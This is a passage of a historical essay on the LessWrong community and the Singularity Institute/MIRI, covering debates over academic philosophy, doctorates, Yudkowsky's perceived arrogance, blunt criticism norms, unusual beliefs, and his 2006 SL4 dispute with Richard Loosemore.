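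The second half of the post lists instructions for writing philosophy, most of which a professor could give to students. Muehlhauser wanted short articles that used the field's standard terms, cited the relevant literature and avoided language unique to LessWrong. He warned that anyone who found no earlier work on their topic had almost certainly not looked hard enough. He also wished that Yudkowsky's ideas were not scattered over hundreds of blog posts in an "idiosyncratic style and vocabulary".

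He later compared different groups' scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test in *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't*. The test consists of three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People with graduate training in philosophy averaged 1.32 out of 3 in an internet survey. MIT students averaged 2.18, and people at a LessWrong meetup averaged 2.69.

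The people at the meetup had chosen to spend their free time on this kind of puzzle, and some had probably seen these three before. The philosophers also scored below a crowd waiting for fireworks beside the Charles River, which averaged 1.53, so there is good reason to doubt that the test measures skill at philosophy.

Mark Linsenmayer, a host of the philosophy podcast *The Partially Examined Life*, was sceptical that "rationality" could justify throwing out more than 90% of philosophy. He recommended following David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind who knows the relevant science thoroughly and does not dismiss the tradition. Muehlhauser responded in January 2013 with *A reply to Mark Linsenmayer about philosophy*. He cited Sturgeon's law, the saying that 90% of everything is crap, and guessed that the figure was 88% for physics and 99% for philosophy.

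But he also said that people could do good philosophy without modern psychology, as Hume and Frege had. He was arguing that particular findings undermine particular methods, which is much easier to defend than the title of the 2011 post. For example, psychologists had found that the brain does not store concepts as strict definitions, so a philosopher who did not know this might spend years looking for a perfect definition of knowledge.

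Some commenters thought Muehlhauser had conceded too much. One said that if Sturgeon's law (90% of everything is crap) covers every field, it is no longer a criticism of philosophy in particular. Another asked what would happen to philosophers who relied on psychology if 90% of that was crap too. This was a good question in 2013, shortly before psychologists found that many of their best-known results would not replicate. A third listed the latest articles in a leading philosophy of science journal and suggested that the criticisms did not apply to them, and Muehlhauser agreed that this kind of work was useful.

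### Readers who already knew the subject

One newcomer to LessWrong had spent thirty years studying science, logic and philosophy. Someone told the newcomer to "learn rationality", saying it would provide a solution to the problem of free will. The newcomer looked up the solution, thought it was mediocre speculation, and complained about the "arrogant obnoxiousness" of the exchange. Yudkowsky's answer is close to compatibilism, the old view that a choice can be free even though it has causes, so a philosopher could agree with all of it and still resent hearing it presented as a discovery.

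A critic with a degree in computer science, who had studied AI, computer security and software verification, criticised Michael Anissimov on a blog run by The New Atlantis, an American journal that is sceptical of transhumanism. Anissimov was a blogger close to the institute who argued for making AI friendly. After malware infected his website, he wrote that he didn't "know jack about viruses". The critic replied that anyone who understood the basics would laugh at the idea of complex software with guaranteed behaviour, let alone behaviour as sophisticated as being friendly. He objected to enthusiasts' "utter lack of humility" about what they did not know, rather than to their ignorance of the technology.

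The technical point is partly right. Computer scientists can prove that some programs do what their specifications require, and in 2009 a team did this for the core of a small operating system. But no one knew how to write a specification for "friendly". The institute said much the same, and said this was why the research was needed. The criticism is stronger against Anissimov, who was warning the public about dangerous software without knowing much about how software goes wrong.

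Some academics tried to help by explaining what reviewers expect. When members discussed whether LessWrong's idea of rationality was parochial, Muehlhauser maintained that it was mainstream cognitive science. A commenter who had reviewed papers in another field was unconvinced, and said that mentioning a standard handbook did not place one's work in the literature. A reviewer would look for recent, influential research articles by people outside the author's circle, with very similar methods or aims, and for an explanation of what the new paper added to them. The commenter had never seen a good introduction of this kind from LessWrong, and admitted that reviewers sometimes rejected a paper because of a bad one, without reading the rest.

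This commenter advised sending the strangest ideas to prestigious journals that occasionally take a risk, and meanwhile publishing smaller, "utterly inarguable" results in specialist journals to convince people that the authors were sane. Someone else joked that there were two ways to become an expert in the institute's field, either to build an AI that ran out of control or to read a particular paper on the drives of AI systems and cite it for everything.

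The title *A Diseased Discipline* still annoyed people four years later. In a 2015 discussion, one commenter said that Muehlhauser lacked the background to dismiss academic philosophy, and that doing so "just makes people not take LW seriously". The commenter added that several very good researchers on causation worked in philosophy departments, and that philosophers had hosted a decision theory conference that MIRI attended. A professional philosopher thought Muehlhauser was right about much of mainstream metaphysics and epistemology, but had overdone the rhetoric and had little feel for what was good in the tradition. Another member found the post a "breath of fresh air" after reading academics who took as many pages to say the same thing politely.

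### Advice against doctorates

The 2014 critic who had read only some of the Sequences also wrote that the community encouraged doctoral students at top-ten universities to drop out and attend its training camps. When other members asked for evidence, it emerged that he had heard about one student from a friend, and he edited the post. A friend of the student explained that the student had attended a long camp, held only once, before the Center for Applied Rationality began its much shorter workshops. The student then returned to his programme and left about a year later to start a company. He already had funding from Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, and could resume his doctorate at any time. The critic acknowledged that he had passed on a rumor and accepted that the student had made the right choice.

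Two people in the same discussion described first-hand experiences, which nobody disproved. One said that on a visit to MIRI, one of their first conversations was with someone who argued against doing a PhD. The other said that some rationalists had "explicitly discouraged" them from getting a doctorate. This person thought that taking the advice would have been one of the worst mistakes of their life, and saw the attitude still spreading.

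A member replied that many people try to talk others out of doctorates, including graduate students and people who have PhDs. That is true, and their advice is often right, since many subjects have far more PhD graduates than academic jobs. But a disillusioned doctoral student is usually describing their own department, whereas a visitor to MIRI heard the advice at an institute whose director had told recruits that they did not need the degree. Two stories from a discussion that began with a list of complaints cannot show how common this was.

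One commenter argued that working on a PhD shows most people how far they are from being experts. LessWrong had nothing that did this, so someone who could write a passable first-year essay might not know how much more a thesis would take. Some readers who had spent a couple of months reading Yudkowsky could sound like him on a forum, though he had spent a decade reading academic literature.

By 2015, people around MIRI openly disagreed about the value of graduate school. Andrew Critch, a MIRI researcher, wrote in *Deliberate Grad School* that friends who cared about existential risk often told him it was a waste of time. He had helped found the Center for Applied Rationality in his spare time during a mathematics PhD, and doubted that an ordinary job would have let him volunteer for weeks at a time. He recommended flexible programmes, such as mathematics or philosophy. He also recommended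 teaching undergraduates, because people with an unfamiliar argument about AI need practice with an audience that doesn't already agree with them. A reader replied that it was striking "how much value there is in academia that I didn't notice", and thought that a rational person would have looked for it.

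## Claims of exceptional ability and how outsiders heard them

Yudkowsky was not modest about his abilities, which probably made academics mind his lack of a degree more. His colleagues also praised one another in public. In 2010 a mathematics student argued on LessWrong that such remarks were making people less willing to think about existential risk. In 2012 the institute's director asked readers what to do about its arrogance.

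### The meteorite question

In November 2009 LessWrong members proposed and voted on questions for Yudkowsky in a discussion of more than 650 comments. According to *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he filmed his replies to the top questions on 11 December, skipping some. The videos appeared in January 2010. One member asked what would happen to research on Friendly AI if he disappeared in a "freak meteorite accident", and whether anyone he knew could continue it.

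Yudkowsky answered that he worked mainly with Marcello Herreshoff, who could not yet replace him but was young and might one day be able to, which he said would be very nice. If a meteorite hit him now, Vassar, then the institute's president, would become responsible for "seeing the planet through to safety". Herreshoff's job would be to recognise "another Eliezer Yudkowsky if one showed up". Yudkowsky said he knew of nobody else who could lead the research, "or I'd be working with them".

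Yudkowsky was asked a question that called for this sort of answer, and a charity that depends on one researcher should have one. Hardly anybody worked on Friendly AI in 2010, so he could have been hard to replace without being a genius. But he went further, describing his successor as a second Yudkowsky and his deputy's job as looking after the planet.

He was much less flattering about himself elsewhere in the same session. He said he was a bit ashamed of how few whole books he had been reading, that he had always struggled to make himself work, and that he felt he did not yet know enough mathematics for the job. Asked who had made interesting progress on Friendly AI without the institute's supervision, he named Wei Dai. Someone who watched all thirty answers would have got a more mixed impression than someone who saw only the one about the meteorite.

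### From one speaker to a whole cause

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (August 2010), multifoliaterose quoted part of the meteorite answer and said he was very disappointed by it. He was a graduate student in pure mathematics who wanted more people to take existential risk seriously.

He argued that a listener who hears a claim that is hard to believe and impossible for them to check will trust the speaker less. If the listener knows that the speaker campaigns against existential risk, some of that distrust spreads to the campaign. He borrowed a comparison from another LessWrong writer, Yvain, who had suggested that people keep mental scores much as the site keeps karma. Someone with a cat allergy takes a few points off cats, and someone who enjoys a witty remark by Richard Dawkins gives a few to atheism. In the same half-conscious way, the listener takes points off the speaker's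 claims and then off the whole idea of reducing existential risk.

He expected the reaction to be strongest when the speaker seemed to want status. Yvain had used the desire for status to explain why people believe conspiracy theories about the 11 September 2001 attacks. Most of society looks down on the believers, but they can feel they have discovered an important secret that everyone else is too complacent to see. A listener who takes the claim about AI for another such theory will assume that the speaker believes it because it makes him feel important. Even people who have no quarrel with the speaker may then avoid the subject, so that they aren't associated with claims that sound incredible.

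All this could happen even if all of Yudkowsky's claims were true. Outsiders could easily take the meteorite answer as a claim that his work mattered more than that of almost anyone alive, and they did not have the information to check that.

The evidence for the argument was thin. multifoliaterose drew on his own acquaintances. Most of the clever people he had met in graduate school who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, but he did not say how many there were. He gave their reasons as he understood them, and he believed that they had become less inclined to think about existential risk. To know that, he would have needed to ask them before they heard of Yudkowsky. He gave no example of anyone avoiding existential risk for fear of being associated with Yudkowsky.

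The students might also have found the claim about AI absurd no matter who made it. Yudkowsky had made the same point about people who objected to his lack of a PhD. If that was the reason, a more modest spokesman would have done little better with them.

From this, multifoliaterose concluded that Yudkowsky had increased existential risk by talking as he did, and that a donation to the institute would probably do more harm than good. Shulman disagreed, and thought the institute had improved the cause's standing overall despite some damage. Even if that was true, multifoliaterose argued, donors should withhold their money until the institute made its staff watch what they said. He had raised the matter privately with Vassar, and understood him to think that the people put off were too irrational to be worth reaching.

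The argument about donations depends on a comparison that nobody had made. If the remarks put off forty mathematicians who each had a 1% chance of working on the problem, the expected loss would be 0.4 of a researcher, and a single mathematician recruited by the same writings would outweigh it. If each had a 10% chance, the expected loss would be four researchers. Neither side knew which estimate was closer to the truth.

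A fairly new member wrote the first comment on *Existential Risk and Public Relations* and thought the post was, if anything, an understatement. This reader was open to contrarian views and cared little about academic respectability, so should have been easy to convert. Writings by Yudkowsky, Hanson and others had convinced the reader that people should take the risks from technology much more seriously. Even so, the reader kept running into "red flags", above all the recent episode in which a member called Roko left the site. The reader had begun to wonder about being associated with the site, even as an occasional commenter.

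That first-hand account supports the argument in part, since the reader wanted to avoid the association. But it is evidence against the claim that distrust spread to the cause, which the reader took more seriously than before.

Other members discussed whether so much should depend on one person. When someone asked about Yudkowsky's qualifications, a supporter answered that he had spent a lot of time thinking and writing about the subject and had produced some influential publications. The questioner thought this was about as much as anyone could expect in such a new field, and that Yudkowsky might even be the most likely person to solve the problem, but that nobody should expect any one person to solve a hard problem. Einstein may have been the most likely person to find a unified theory of physics, since he had already had comparable insights, but he never found one.

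In reply, one member conceded that the situation was neither normal nor good. This member thought there was no field yet because too few people understood the problem, and that the difficulty should be visibly smaller in another ten years. A small field can explain why a project has one leading researcher, but it also leaves outsiders with nobody independent to ask about him. One commenter imagined a politician or billionaire who wanted to do the right thing but lacked the expertise to judge. The commenter asked how this person should decide if most AI researchers said there was no danger and the institute said those researchers did not understand the problem. One supporter had advised doubters to "Level up first", meaning to learn enough to evaluate the arguments, which few politicians have time to do.

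### The critic's own public relations

A few days later, in a more personal post, multifoliaterose argued that nobody could have good reason to think himself the most important person in history before he had visibly and decisively changed humanity's fate. Yudkowsky objected that under this rule nobody would ever be allowed to believe they were saving the world. He wanted critics to examine his premises about AI rather than reject them because of what they implied about him.

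In the comments, multifoliaterose, who had accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence, gave him less than one chance in a billion of playing a critical role in the Friendly AI project he was working on, which was itself a claim of near certainty. Yudkowsky asked what multifoliaterose thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky didn't. Another commenter made a rough estimate of at least one in ten thousand and pointed out that a figure as low as one in a billion is hard to defend. If you are 90% sure of the reasoning behind the lower figure and give the other estimate a 10% chance of being right, the combined probability is about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times higher than one in a billion.

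By October he regretted much of this. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he listed eight mistakes he had made and noted the irony of having told the institute to pay more attention to its public relations. He had started posting during the Singularity Summit, when the staff were too busy to answer, and some readers saw the timing as an ambush. He had criticised without praising anything, posted while upset, and made personal remarks without first trying a gentler approach. He had also stated his very low opinion of the project's chances before giving his reasons.

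He had also said that the institute was not open enough about its work, without explaining that he was sceptical of nearly all charities until he saw evidence that they did some good. His comparison with charities in poor countries made matters worse. He had donated only to one of these charities, and readers decided that he was campaigning for them and against work on existential risk.

His worst mistake was probably not showing the posts to a supporter of the institute first. When he later talked to Shulman at length, he found he had misread some of the institute's policies and had not known about some of its activities, which he now thought valuable. The episode fits his theory fairly well, because readers saw an opinion that seemed extreme, decided he was hostile, and gave less weight to the rest of what he wrote, some of which was reasonable.

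In February 2014 he added a note to the original post saying he had based it on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute. He still considered the concerns legitimate, but thought they had mattered less than he had supposed and did not apply to MIRI in 2014. He withdrew his judgement of the institute more than his account of how listeners react.

### Why mathematicians do not boast

Muehlhauser had been executive director for about two months when he published *Leveling Up in Rationality*, which used examples from his own life to show that training in rationality could greatly benefit a person. Some readers heard something closer to "I'm super-awesome. Don't you wish you were more like me?" Muehlhauser (2012) treated this as part of a pattern in *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem*, a post that received 307 comments. In it, he asked for the worst examples of the institute's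 arrogance, for subjects on which it was too arrogant or not arrogant enough, and for advice.

He also printed a letter from a friend who knew academic mathematicians and undergraduates at Caltech, a leading science university. The friend wrote that these people consider it taboo to "toot your own horn". They expect people to show their ability only through their achievements, and everyone from a Fields Medal winner to a failure must appear not to care about being clever. The friend suspected that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky did not know this because they had no formal technical training.

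Muehlhauser once boasted that everybody at the institute's discussions knew and applied "an insane amount of all the major sciences". The friend said this would make any Caltech undergraduate roll their eyes, because it might be a lot by the general public's standards but not by scientists' standards. To the friend, Yudkowsky's arrogance looked like a sign that he did not know the technical subjects, which was one reason the friend gave nothing until meeting someone from the institute in person.

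This is stronger evidence than multifoliaterose had, because the friend was describing their own decision. But it comes from only one donor, who did give in the end.

Several commenters confirmed the taboo against claiming exceptional ability. One who had been through graduate school in physics said that showing neither real nor false modesty was "a major red flag" and the mark of a crank. Stephen Hawking did not use the term "Hawking radiation" and Richard Feynman did not use the term "Feynman diagrams", at least in public.

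Another physicist described helping an undergraduate prepare a talk for colleagues. She had put "Dr" before her supervisors' names, and one of them told her that particle physicists don't use titles among themselves because everybody has a doctorate or is about to get one.

The physicist guessed at where the custom came from. Physics departments select people of very high ability, and most people in any such group are near the bottom of its range. Suppose a department were a random sample of people at least two standard deviations above average, who make up about 2.3% of the population. About 73% of them would be within half a standard deviation of the cut-off. They were the best at their schools but are now ordinary among their colleagues, and may not enjoy hearing about it from the few who are still exceptional. The arithmetic holds if ability follows a bell curve, but the physicist acknowledged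 that using it to explain a rule about manners was speculation.

The taboo among physicists seems to cover only what people say about their own achievements, so a physicist can obey it and still look down on everybody outside physics. Physics Today's *Arrogance a dangerous weapon of the physics trade* warned physicists that arrogance could lose them arguments they needed to win, and that people had used it to discredit ideas such as evolution.

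The taboo on boasting is a poor test of whether someone is right, since a trained mathematician will present even a bad idea modestly and a self-taught one may boast about a good idea. But the friend had few technical publications by Yudkowsky to judge, and people who have spent years among mathematicians have usually picked up their manners. It was therefore reasonable for the friend to treat Yudkowsky's boasting as some evidence that he lacked the training, and just as reasonable to drop that inference after meeting the people involved.

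In the same discussion, multifoliaterose agreed with the descriptions of academic life and said he had been writing from that culture in 2010. He had since realised that academics have an unusually strong norm of modesty, and that his criticism had been mistaken to that extent. People in business or politics may expect someone asking for money to sound confident.

Readers who believed the boasts could be put off too. Before he joined, Muehlhauser assumed that he "wasn't special enough" to apply to the institute even as an unpaid visiting fellow. Louie Helm, a member of its circle, had to call him and talk him into applying, and other people who thought the same about themselves presumably never got such a call.

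### Claims that nobody could find

The friend's letter mentioned Yudkowsky's "claim of world-class mathematical ability". One commenter on *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* asked around and found nobody who remembered when he had made it. As far as people could recall, he had said he wished he were better at mathematics, and had once looked for an assistant who was good at it. He had called himself something like a spoiled mathematical prodigy, meaning he was quick as a child and nobody had made him work. A member estimated that he knew about as much mathematics as a third- or fourth-year university student. Muehlhauser said the institute had considered hiring an advanced tutor for Yudkowsky, who was very good but "not Terence Tao" (one of the world's leading mathematicians).

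Yudkowsky challenged readers to find any place where he had called himself a mathematical genius. He suspected that many people have an instinctive alarm that goes off when someone attempts more than their social status allows, and that they "then invent data to fit the supposed pattern".

A reader who had followed the site for a while took up the challenge in a first post. The reader pointed to an old post in which Yudkowsky compared himself with E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a famous book on probability theory. In this reader's summary, Yudkowsky implied that he was approaching Jaynes's level and was disappointed to learn that he was not the cleverest person Herreshoff knew. Yudkowsky "confessed" to the possibility that he was no genius, and thought it about as likely that he had simply not studied enough mathematics as a child. He never claimed there to be a genius, but it is easy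 to see how someone could later remember that he had.

A commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that writing the code for an AI would not be very hard for someone with the right gifts, and that he was holding back only because it would be wrong to do it yet. Another member was sure Yudkowsky had never said this and would have thought less of him if he had. The commenter became less confident of the memory and did not look for the source.

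A third complaint came from a reader who had always found it arrogant, and very self-serving, of the institute to claim that giving it money was the best donation anybody could make. Accepting the claim meant believing that human-level AI was possible, that friendly AI was possible, that the institute would affect the outcome, and that the reader's own money would help it do so. Muehlhauser thought he had heard the claim somewhere but could not find it. Another commenter found it in Yudkowsky's answer to the fifth question in the 2010 videos. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky was more forceful about this than he was.

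People seem to have remembered an overall impression of Yudkowsky and filled in the details later, some accurately and some not. This is close to the scorekeeping in multifoliaterose's argument. It also limits what the institute could achieve by correcting false reports, since the impression came from many things he really had said.

Alexander Kruel, the German reader who had asked for the institute's evidence in 2010, posted a collection of these claims. In one, Yudkowsky described leaving an ordinary AI conference early because he found the researchers so far below the field's leading figures. Muehlhauser replied that he could "smell the 'arrogance'" but wanted to know whether any of the statements was false.

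One commenter replied that several of the claims amounted to saying that Yudkowsky understood AI far better than almost everyone who worked on it. The commenter found this improbable on its face, because the field included companies such as Google and IBM that had done great things, and said Yudkowsky would need greater achievements to make it believable. Another commenter thought Muehlhauser was being a bit defensive when he asked for examples of arrogance and then asked whether they were true.

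### What readers told the institute to do

Many commenters said that the institute should produce results before it praised itself. One told Muehlhauser that the articles about rationality powers looked "really self-congratulatory and, well, lame", and noted that the institute could not get one volunteer in 200 to spread some links. Muehlhauser answered that *Creating Friendly AI* had been far ahead of its time, that the Sequences were "simply awesome", and that Yudkowsky, who wrote both, had also written the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction ever. He suspected that many people's doubts would disappear if they could talk to Shulman for two hours, although the institute could not spare Shulman to do only that.

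A second member replied by describing how the list would sound to an outsider. Yudkowsky had written something eleven years earlier that he now considered out of date, then a series of blog posts that some people liked, and then he had rewritten Harry Potter. The member asked, "How is this relevant to saving the world, again?" A third member had found the Harry Potter story very useful for making arguments about existential risk credible to people their own age, many of whom had read and loved it. But the story helps only with people who have read it, whereas a list of journal articles also impresses people who haven't read the articles.

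Muehlhauser's idea about Shulman and the friend's experience both suggest that people who met the staff often came away impressed, while those who only read about them had to take their ability on trust. One commenter suggested recording the institute's conversations and publishing the good parts. The same person warned that donors wanted proof of effectiveness more than of intelligence, because bright and earnest people have often wasted their effort.

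People suggested results that would be convincing, including new theorems, a program that could play the board game Go, and an end to poverty in Haiti. One commenter mockingly called the institute's members gurus with magical powers and asked why they couldn't produce a scientific paper, as thousands of ordinary researchers do, if only to show that they could.

When people pressed for papers by Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser said he was not at all confident that writing them was the best use of Yudkowsky's time for reducing existential risk. One reader said this sounded as if Yudkowsky was always right and didn't need approval from the "unwashed academic masses", while accepting that Muehlhauser hadn't meant it that way. Another member called that an aggressive reading, but a third had read the remark almost the same way. Muehlhauser had made an ordinary point about priorities, but by then some readers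 were quick to hear arrogance in what the institute said.

One person also doubted that papers would change anyone's behaviour, since "publish more" sounded a lot like "hire a PhD". A long-time donor replied that the shortage of papers was one of the main reasons they had wondered whether to keep giving.

Other advice was about wording. Several people held up Shulman as a model because he made strong arguments without drawing attention to himself. One contributor often left out examples from his own life because readers would probably take them for boasting, and someone suggested attributing them to "my friend" instead.

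Praise from other people avoids this problem because readers don't have to take the institute's word. An applied physicist with a doctorate from Caltech could not make sense of Yudkowsky's explanation of a quantum experiment, and respected him mainly because Hanson did. Another reader was impressed that John Baez and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took Yudkowsky seriously. Such support did not persuade everyone. When Aaronson posted a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the first commenter found Yudkowsky very confident for somebody discussing things no one had ever seen.

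One member proposed that Yudkowsky make the arrogant remarks, since everyone already knew what he was like, and that the rest of the staff imitate Shulman. Colleagues with something true but arrogant to say could write it for him. An opponent replied that Yudkowsky was a real person and not a figurehead, and that the kind of people the institute wanted would stop believing him once they found out. The member then suggested only that Yudkowsky be the one to say such things when they needed saying. That would hardly have helped with the friend at Caltech or multifoliaterose's fellow students, because Yudkowsky was the person they had heard of.

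Many readers did not want Yudkowsky to change. The LessWrong wiki's page on free will called it one of the easiest of the hard questions and claimed that the site had "fully and completely dissolved" it. One reader thought this sounded like a playground taunt. Another member disliked the page so much that he logged in to delete the passage, then discovered that Yudkowsky had put it there himself. But a third had worked out the same answer when young and was used to seeing philosophers politely discuss it as one position among many. This reader found it "thoroughly refreshing" that somebody simply called it the solution, and decided that Yudkowsky was worth reading further.

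Yudkowsky wanted any explanation of his reputation to also explain why some people could not stand the young Harry in his story, whose manner they disliked as much as Yudkowsky's own. One commenter fit this pattern poorly, because he thought Harry was a horrible little jerk but still recommended the book and had given the institute hundreds of dollars.

The member who had logged in to delete the passage told Yudkowsky that he needed some arrogance to do his job and should keep it, as long as he did not come to think himself too good to learn from others. Another commenter warned that nobody would give money to an organisation that described its plans for saving the world in very humble terms. This commenter wanted Muehlhauser or Yudkowsky to become the Tim Ferriss of rationality. Ferriss is an author who boasts entertainingly and, in the commenter's opinion, delivers what he promises. Muehlhauser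 said he would certainly try. A different reader begged him not to, quoting his description of himself as an autodidact who "now consumes whole fields of knowledge in mere weeks". The description made the reader want to ignore him, as the reader already ignored Ferriss.

Arrogance was not the main concern for some outsiders. One, who knew the institute only through LessWrong, would have been no more likely to donate if it became half as arrogant, because he expected its work to achieve almost nothing. He did think that people were more likely to be cranks the more they boasted relative to what they had done. Four months later, Karnofsky, who could influence far more money, raised the gap between the institute's claims of superior rationality and its record in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*.

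## Blunt argument, unusual beliefs and the charge of being a cult

When Muehlhauser asked LessWrong about the institute's arrogance, readers criticised him in public, often without much tact. Members valued this bluntness because they thought that people who care about the truth should point out each other's mistakes, and that politeness often gets in the way. Many also took pride in beliefs that most people find ridiculous. A newcomer who saw harsh replies, strange beliefs and one much-quoted founder could easily wonder whether the community was a cult, and by 2010 members were discussing the question themselves.

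### Rules for criticism

A person who declares Crocker's Rules tells others that they need not be tactful with them. The name comes from Lee Daniel Crocker, a programmer who worked on Wikipedia's early software. Softening a criticism takes effort and can hide what the critic means. An author whose argument fails at the second step learns more from "the second step is wrong" than from two paragraphs of praise that end with a question about it. Declaring the rules does not entitle a person to be blunt with others.

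Muehlhauser had declared Crocker's Rules some time before the discussion of arrogance. The commenter mentioned this declaration before telling him that his articles about rationality powers looked lame, and hoped the criticism would not come across as an attack. Muehlhauser said he appreciated the comment's tone and content. The rules worked here because the critic knew he had asked for honesty.

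Newcomers had usually made no such declaration, but strangers still voted on their comments. Most members' settings hid any comment with a score below minus three, so a comment with four more downvotes than upvotes was nearly invisible. Members could cast four downvotes for each point of karma they had, so someone with 500 karma could cast 2,000 and a newcomer with ten could cast 40. One critic, who needed another 413 points before he could downvote anything, thought this let an elite control the site. A defender answered that the limit kept trolls from gaming the system, and that the software was a lightly modified copy of Reddit's. Both descriptions are fair. The limit gave established members far more say than newcomers over which comments disappeared, whether or not anyone planned it.

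One member, confident and outgoing in person, felt very exposed when commenting on LessWrong. In conversation this person relied on body language to tell how people took a remark, but a comment on the site "would just sit there, awaiting judgement". For over a year the member abandoned four out of every five comments before posting them, and anxiously deleted dozens of others right after posting them. The site seemed cold and harsh for a long time. The member stayed, learned to avoid comments that were likely to end in misery, and later thought LessWrong had become much friendlier.

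Another reader enjoyed the site but avoided rationalists in person. Rationalists pressed this reader to derive ordinary preferences from an explicit utility function, whereas equally clever people outside the community accepted "I'm not sure why, but I don't feel like doing xyz right now." The reader admitted having met only a few rationalists. An organiser of the London meetup would have expected such behaviour online but not face to face, and someone else found people easier to deal with in person than on the site.

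Members never agreed on how much bluntness was useful. In August 2025 LessWrong's chief moderator, Oliver Habryka, banned Said Achmiz, a persistent critic of other people's posts. One reason he gave was that answering Achmiz's criticisms took far more effort than writing them. *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* objected that the ban went against the site's stated values. Its writer conceded that Achmiz was not one of the kind or sympathetic members, but could think of nobody better at exposing a lack of rigour.

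### Beliefs that sound absurd

Cryonics was the unusual belief that newcomers were most likely to encounter. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued for weeks about how suddenly AI might overtake people, but both favored cryonics. The postscript to the book of their debate opens with Hanson's "We Agree: Get Froze", followed by Yudkowsky's "You Only Live Twice".

In August 2010 a long-time reader complained that too many new posts were about cryonics, AI, evolutionary psychology and puzzles in decision theory, and too few about reasoning. Another member, replying under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, argued that thinking calmly about strange ideas, such as having your head frozen, was practice for thinking about AI. People tend to reject a claim because it sounds absurd, without looking at the argument, a habit the community called the absurdity heuristic. The same member accepted that LessWrong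 returned to its favourite examples too often, which might keep newer people away.

The first reader suggested a better way to teach people not to trust their sense of absurdity, which was to use claims that sound absurd but have a great deal of evidence behind them. Physics has many, such as the fact that clocks run at different speeds at different heights. A student who learns from those examples finds out that the feeling was wrong. Nobody yet knows whether it is wrong about cryonics or the singularity, so a student taught with them may only be learning to ignore a warning.

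The combination of beliefs could be more worrying than any one of them. If five unpopular views were unrelated, and one thoughtful person in ten held each, only one in 100,000 would hold all five. When a visitor meets a roomful of people who accept cryonics, many-worlds, a coming intelligence explosion and a few other unusual ideas, something must have led them all there. It could be a good method of reasoning or a persuasive writer, and the visitor can't tell which from the list of beliefs. In 2014 a commenter said that outsiders become suspicious when members seem to have "cut'n'pasted the leader's opinions into their heads", and that this certainly happened around LessWrong.

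Some beliefs had little to do with the site's subject. When someone asked in 2014 how to go further than attending meetups and signing up for cryonics, a member suggested donating to MIRI, moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, signing up one's children for cryonics, joining a polyamorous community and building a Friendly AI. Another member asked what polyamory had to do with anything. A third said that members saw it as no better or worse than monogamy and that many did not practise it.

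### The 2006 argument on SL4

One of the examples of arrogance that readers gave Muehlhauser in 2012 was a message Yudkowsky had sent to the SL4 list in August 2006. The commenter who linked to it believed that five more minutes' thought would have let the other man, Richard Loosemore, save face. Instead, according to the commenter, Loosemore and at least one friend were still going around the internet running down anything connected with Yudkowsky. Loosemore was an AI researcher who by 2012 was teaching mathematics, physics and cognitive neuroscience to undergraduates at Wells College in New York State.

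They had been arguing about a famous experiment, described in part of a book chapter that Yudkowsky had sent to the list. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about Linda, an imaginary woman of 31 who is outspoken, studied philosophy and used to go on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first. The conjunction fallacy is psychologists' name for this mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone.

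Loosemore (2006) replied on 3 May, in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, that the students might not be making a mistake. He reposted the argument in August in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*. In his view, people who see the two options side by side take the shorter one to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so they sensibly judge it less likely, and a clear question would have said that Linda might or might not be active in the feminist movement. Loosemore thought this mattered for AI because researchers who regard the human mind as a badly designed calculator of probabilities may build their machines around probability and overlook the more powerful things that minds do.

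Tversky and Kahneman had already tried almost the wording Loosemore wanted. In 1983 they offered people the option "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% still ranked the feminist bank teller higher, down from 85%. This suggests that Loosemore's explanation accounts for part of the result, but clearly not all of it.

On 25 August Yudkowsky told Loosemore at length that he had not read the literature. Loosemore had described trying another of the psychologists' puzzles, a bet on one of three strings of green and red die rolls. He picked the second string, which is the first with one more roll added at the front. Anyone who rolls the second string has also rolled the first, so the first is the better bet. Loosemore said he had been rushing, missed the difference in length, and compared the proportions of green and red. Yudkowsky correctly pointed out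 that this was the psychologists' own explanation, that people judge how probable something is by how typical it looks.

Yudkowsky then went further than his evidence allowed. Loosemore had named eleven researchers to show that he knew the subject. Yudkowsky looked up two, found no papers by them on heuristics and biases, and concluded that Loosemore had "no idea the field of heuristics and biases exists". But the eleven included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who had written a review of exactly this debate. Yudkowsky ended with "RTFM!", a rude programmers' abbreviation for "read the manual".

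Loosemore said that he had offered to let an outside expert settle the matter and to accept any expert anyone proposed. Yudkowsky then accused him of dishonesty, banned him and told the list to drop the subject. Yudkowsky later said that Loosemore had falsely claimed to be an experienced cognitive scientist who knew all about the conjunction fallacy. Loosemore denied being dishonest and said that Yudkowsky had quoted him out of context.

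People who had been on the list, or who later read the archive, mostly thought the ban was too harsh, even if they agreed with Yudkowsky about the psychology. One found it obnoxious of Loosemore to ask for an outside judge in an argument that facts and logic should decide, but also said that no honourable person would use the power to ban someone in his own dispute. An academic would probably have found Loosemore's request normal, because journals settle arguments by sending them to referees.

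A member who had seen many of the emails remembered that SL4 was much quieter for months afterwards, probably because people were disgusted. Many of them moved to a new list that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set up. This is unusually direct evidence that bluntness drove people away, although the member gave no figures and another replied that any quarrel makes some people leave.

The two men never reconciled. In a later LessWrong discussion, Yudkowsky called Loosemore a "permanent idiot", and Loosemore asked whether Yudkowsky would like to discuss that with him or with his attorney. Another member thought Loosemore was mostly wrong about AI but wanted the discussion to happen, and told Yudkowsky that personal animosity was clouding both men's judgement.

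### Roko's departure

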